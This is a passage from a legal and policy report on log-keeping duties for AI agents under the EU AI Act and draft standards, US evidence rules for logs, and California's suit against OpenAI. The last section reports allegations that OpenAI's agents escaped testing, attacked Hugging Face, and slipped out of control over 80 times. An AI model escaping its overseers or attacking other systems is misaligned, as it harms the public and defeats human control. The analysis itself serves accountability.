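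Providers' duty to store logs, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19, is almost identical to deployers' duty in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep logs for at least six months, though other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

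Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer that uses a hosted agent may hold few logs, and it has no duty to obtain the logs of another company's agent. The six-month minimum is also short for a legal dispute, since people can often bring contract claims for several years. A company that expects a dispute should keep its logs longer.

None of these articles mentions tamper evidence or requires a record of handoffs between agents. A company could apparently meet the storage duties with a log that its own staff can rewrite. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

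These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in a regulation of 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The official reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

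The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but some systems may be exempt from parts of them. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. For machinery, which includes many robots, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

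Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on links between companies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use such an agreement to obtain logs from a supplier. But the rule exempts most free and open-source components, and it doesn't cover an independent company's agent that only sends the system a message.

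### Two logging standards

Standards bodies are working on the details that Article 12 leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical basis for logging, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

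On 5 June 2026 Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage. ISO lists it as "under publication", meaning it is in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. The European standard was less advanced, going out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 according to its page.

The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN, 2025) requires an organisation to identify what it needs to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs. But it lists checks for tampering only among the things that logging "can include", and in standards "can" marks a possibility rather than a requirement. It also lists "decision handoffs" between AI systems only as a possible source of log data. It requires logs to make connections between events traceable, but only where this is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose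 and necessary to manage risk. That requirement may cover a handoff in a dangerous system, though a provider has considerable room to decide that it doesn't.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a clause on log protection, but its table of contents lists no clause on handoffs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs whether a system worked as the approved version should, within its intended purpose. An authority could know this and still not know which of two companies' agents caused a loss.

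Two details in this draft would help with attribution. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also defines "event" to include an expected change that doesn't occur. An agent's failure to send a stop command could therefore count as an event, although the definition alone does not require anyone to log it.

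### A proposal to record every handoff

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should require records of handoffs before courts have to improvise. At each handoff between agents, the log would have to show:

- which agent acted
- what instructions it received
- what outputs it produced
- which developer built it

The proposal also includes a standard way to verify an agent's identity and link it to its developer, because a claimant with a complete log of anonymous agents would still not know whom to sue. Finally, legislators would set rules for dividing liability when agents from several developers work together in a combination no human chose. Srinivasan leaves open whether the rules should impose joint liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent.

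The four fields would have settled much of Dana's case, since the planner's entry would have included the invoice as it arrived. But they identify the developer and omit the operator and the principal. If Dana's company had bought its planner from a vendor and configured it badly, the record would identify the vendor instead of Dana's company. The proposal would work better with a field for the operator and a link to the grant under which the agent acted. It also doesn't require tamper evidence, and each company could still write its own version of the handoff unless both had to sign a receipt for it.

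Observer predicts that large buyers will demand such records from their vendors before regulators do, and notes that aviation got its maintenance records because insurers and buyers required them. This could work for a bank and its software vendor, but it would do less for small firms and members of the public, who can't negotiate the terms.

### How a log becomes evidence

A party that wants to use a log in court has to show that the log is what the party claims. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the log authentic. A certificate from a qualified person can meet this requirement for records generated by an electronic system, under Rule 902(13), and for copied data, under Rule 902(14).

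To verify a copy, the expert typically compares hashes. If the log on the company's server and the file on the expert's laptop have the same hash, the copy is exact. The match doesn't show whether the log was changed before it was copied. If an employee changed the account number in March and the expert copied the file in May, the hashes will match and the certificate will be correct. A hash that the company gave to an outside party in February would reveal the change.

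Hearsay rules, a separate obstacle, restrict the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what someone said is true, mainly because the other side can't question the speaker. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says these rules probably don't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But a log may also contain statements by people, such as an email from Dana. A court can admit these under the business records exception if an employee made the record at about the time of the event, as a regular part of the company's work, and nothing suggests that it is untrustworthy. A summary written after the supplier complained would probably fail this test. The supplier could still use statements by Dana's company against the company.

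An authentic record can still be false, like a signed invoice with the wrong account number. According to the evidence committee's notes, a certificate of authenticity under Rule 902(13) does not stop the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, studies how federal courts applied the rule between 2020 and April 2026. It reports that a memo for the evidence committee criticised the wording for mixing up authentication and reliability, but also warned that scrapping the rule could cause problems for simple machine records.

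**Proposed Rule 707.** In August 2025 the committee published a proposed rule for machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Courts already test experts' methods under Rule 702, but a party might avoid that test by presenting the output without an expert. After mixed comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to move the proposal forward. Its revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The other side would also have to receive notice. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it will be more than three years before any version can take effect.

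The draft would probably not apply to a bank's record that a payment left at 10:00:05, because that record involves no expert judgment, but it could well apply to a language model's conclusion that the planner caused the loss. The best methods for reaching such conclusions still miss the decisive step in about half of cases on a standard benchmark, so a court would have good reason to demand more than the model's answer. Under the draft's notes, courts should consider what records the AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

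**Faked evidence.** The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. To trigger an inquiry, a party would need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The definition covers text, so the rule could apply to log entries fabricated with generative AI, but not to an employee who changed two digits by hand. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such cases. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

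### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

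The state is suing over the company's safeguards, so it doesn't need to divide responsibility among the 700 agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Critics of Matthias make much the same argument, that someone can foresee a risk without predicting the particular attack.

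One claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. The other is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. The most useful evidence for these claims will probably be alerts, internal warnings and records of who decided to continue testing. The agents' messages can still help show what the company could have noticed, and when.

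Company-wide records also matter because the suit covers more than one incident. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants court orders to stop the conduct, repayment of any profits from it, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named companies would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the attack, they would owe $3.5 million. A court could also count misleading statements or use another unit. Either sum would be small for OpenAI, so the court orders and the repayment of profits could matter more.

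OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If other labs used similar safeguards, that could help OpenAI argue that it met the normal standard of care. But OpenAI's reply could also help California, because it would be hard for the company to argue that a problem every major lab had identified was unforeseeable.
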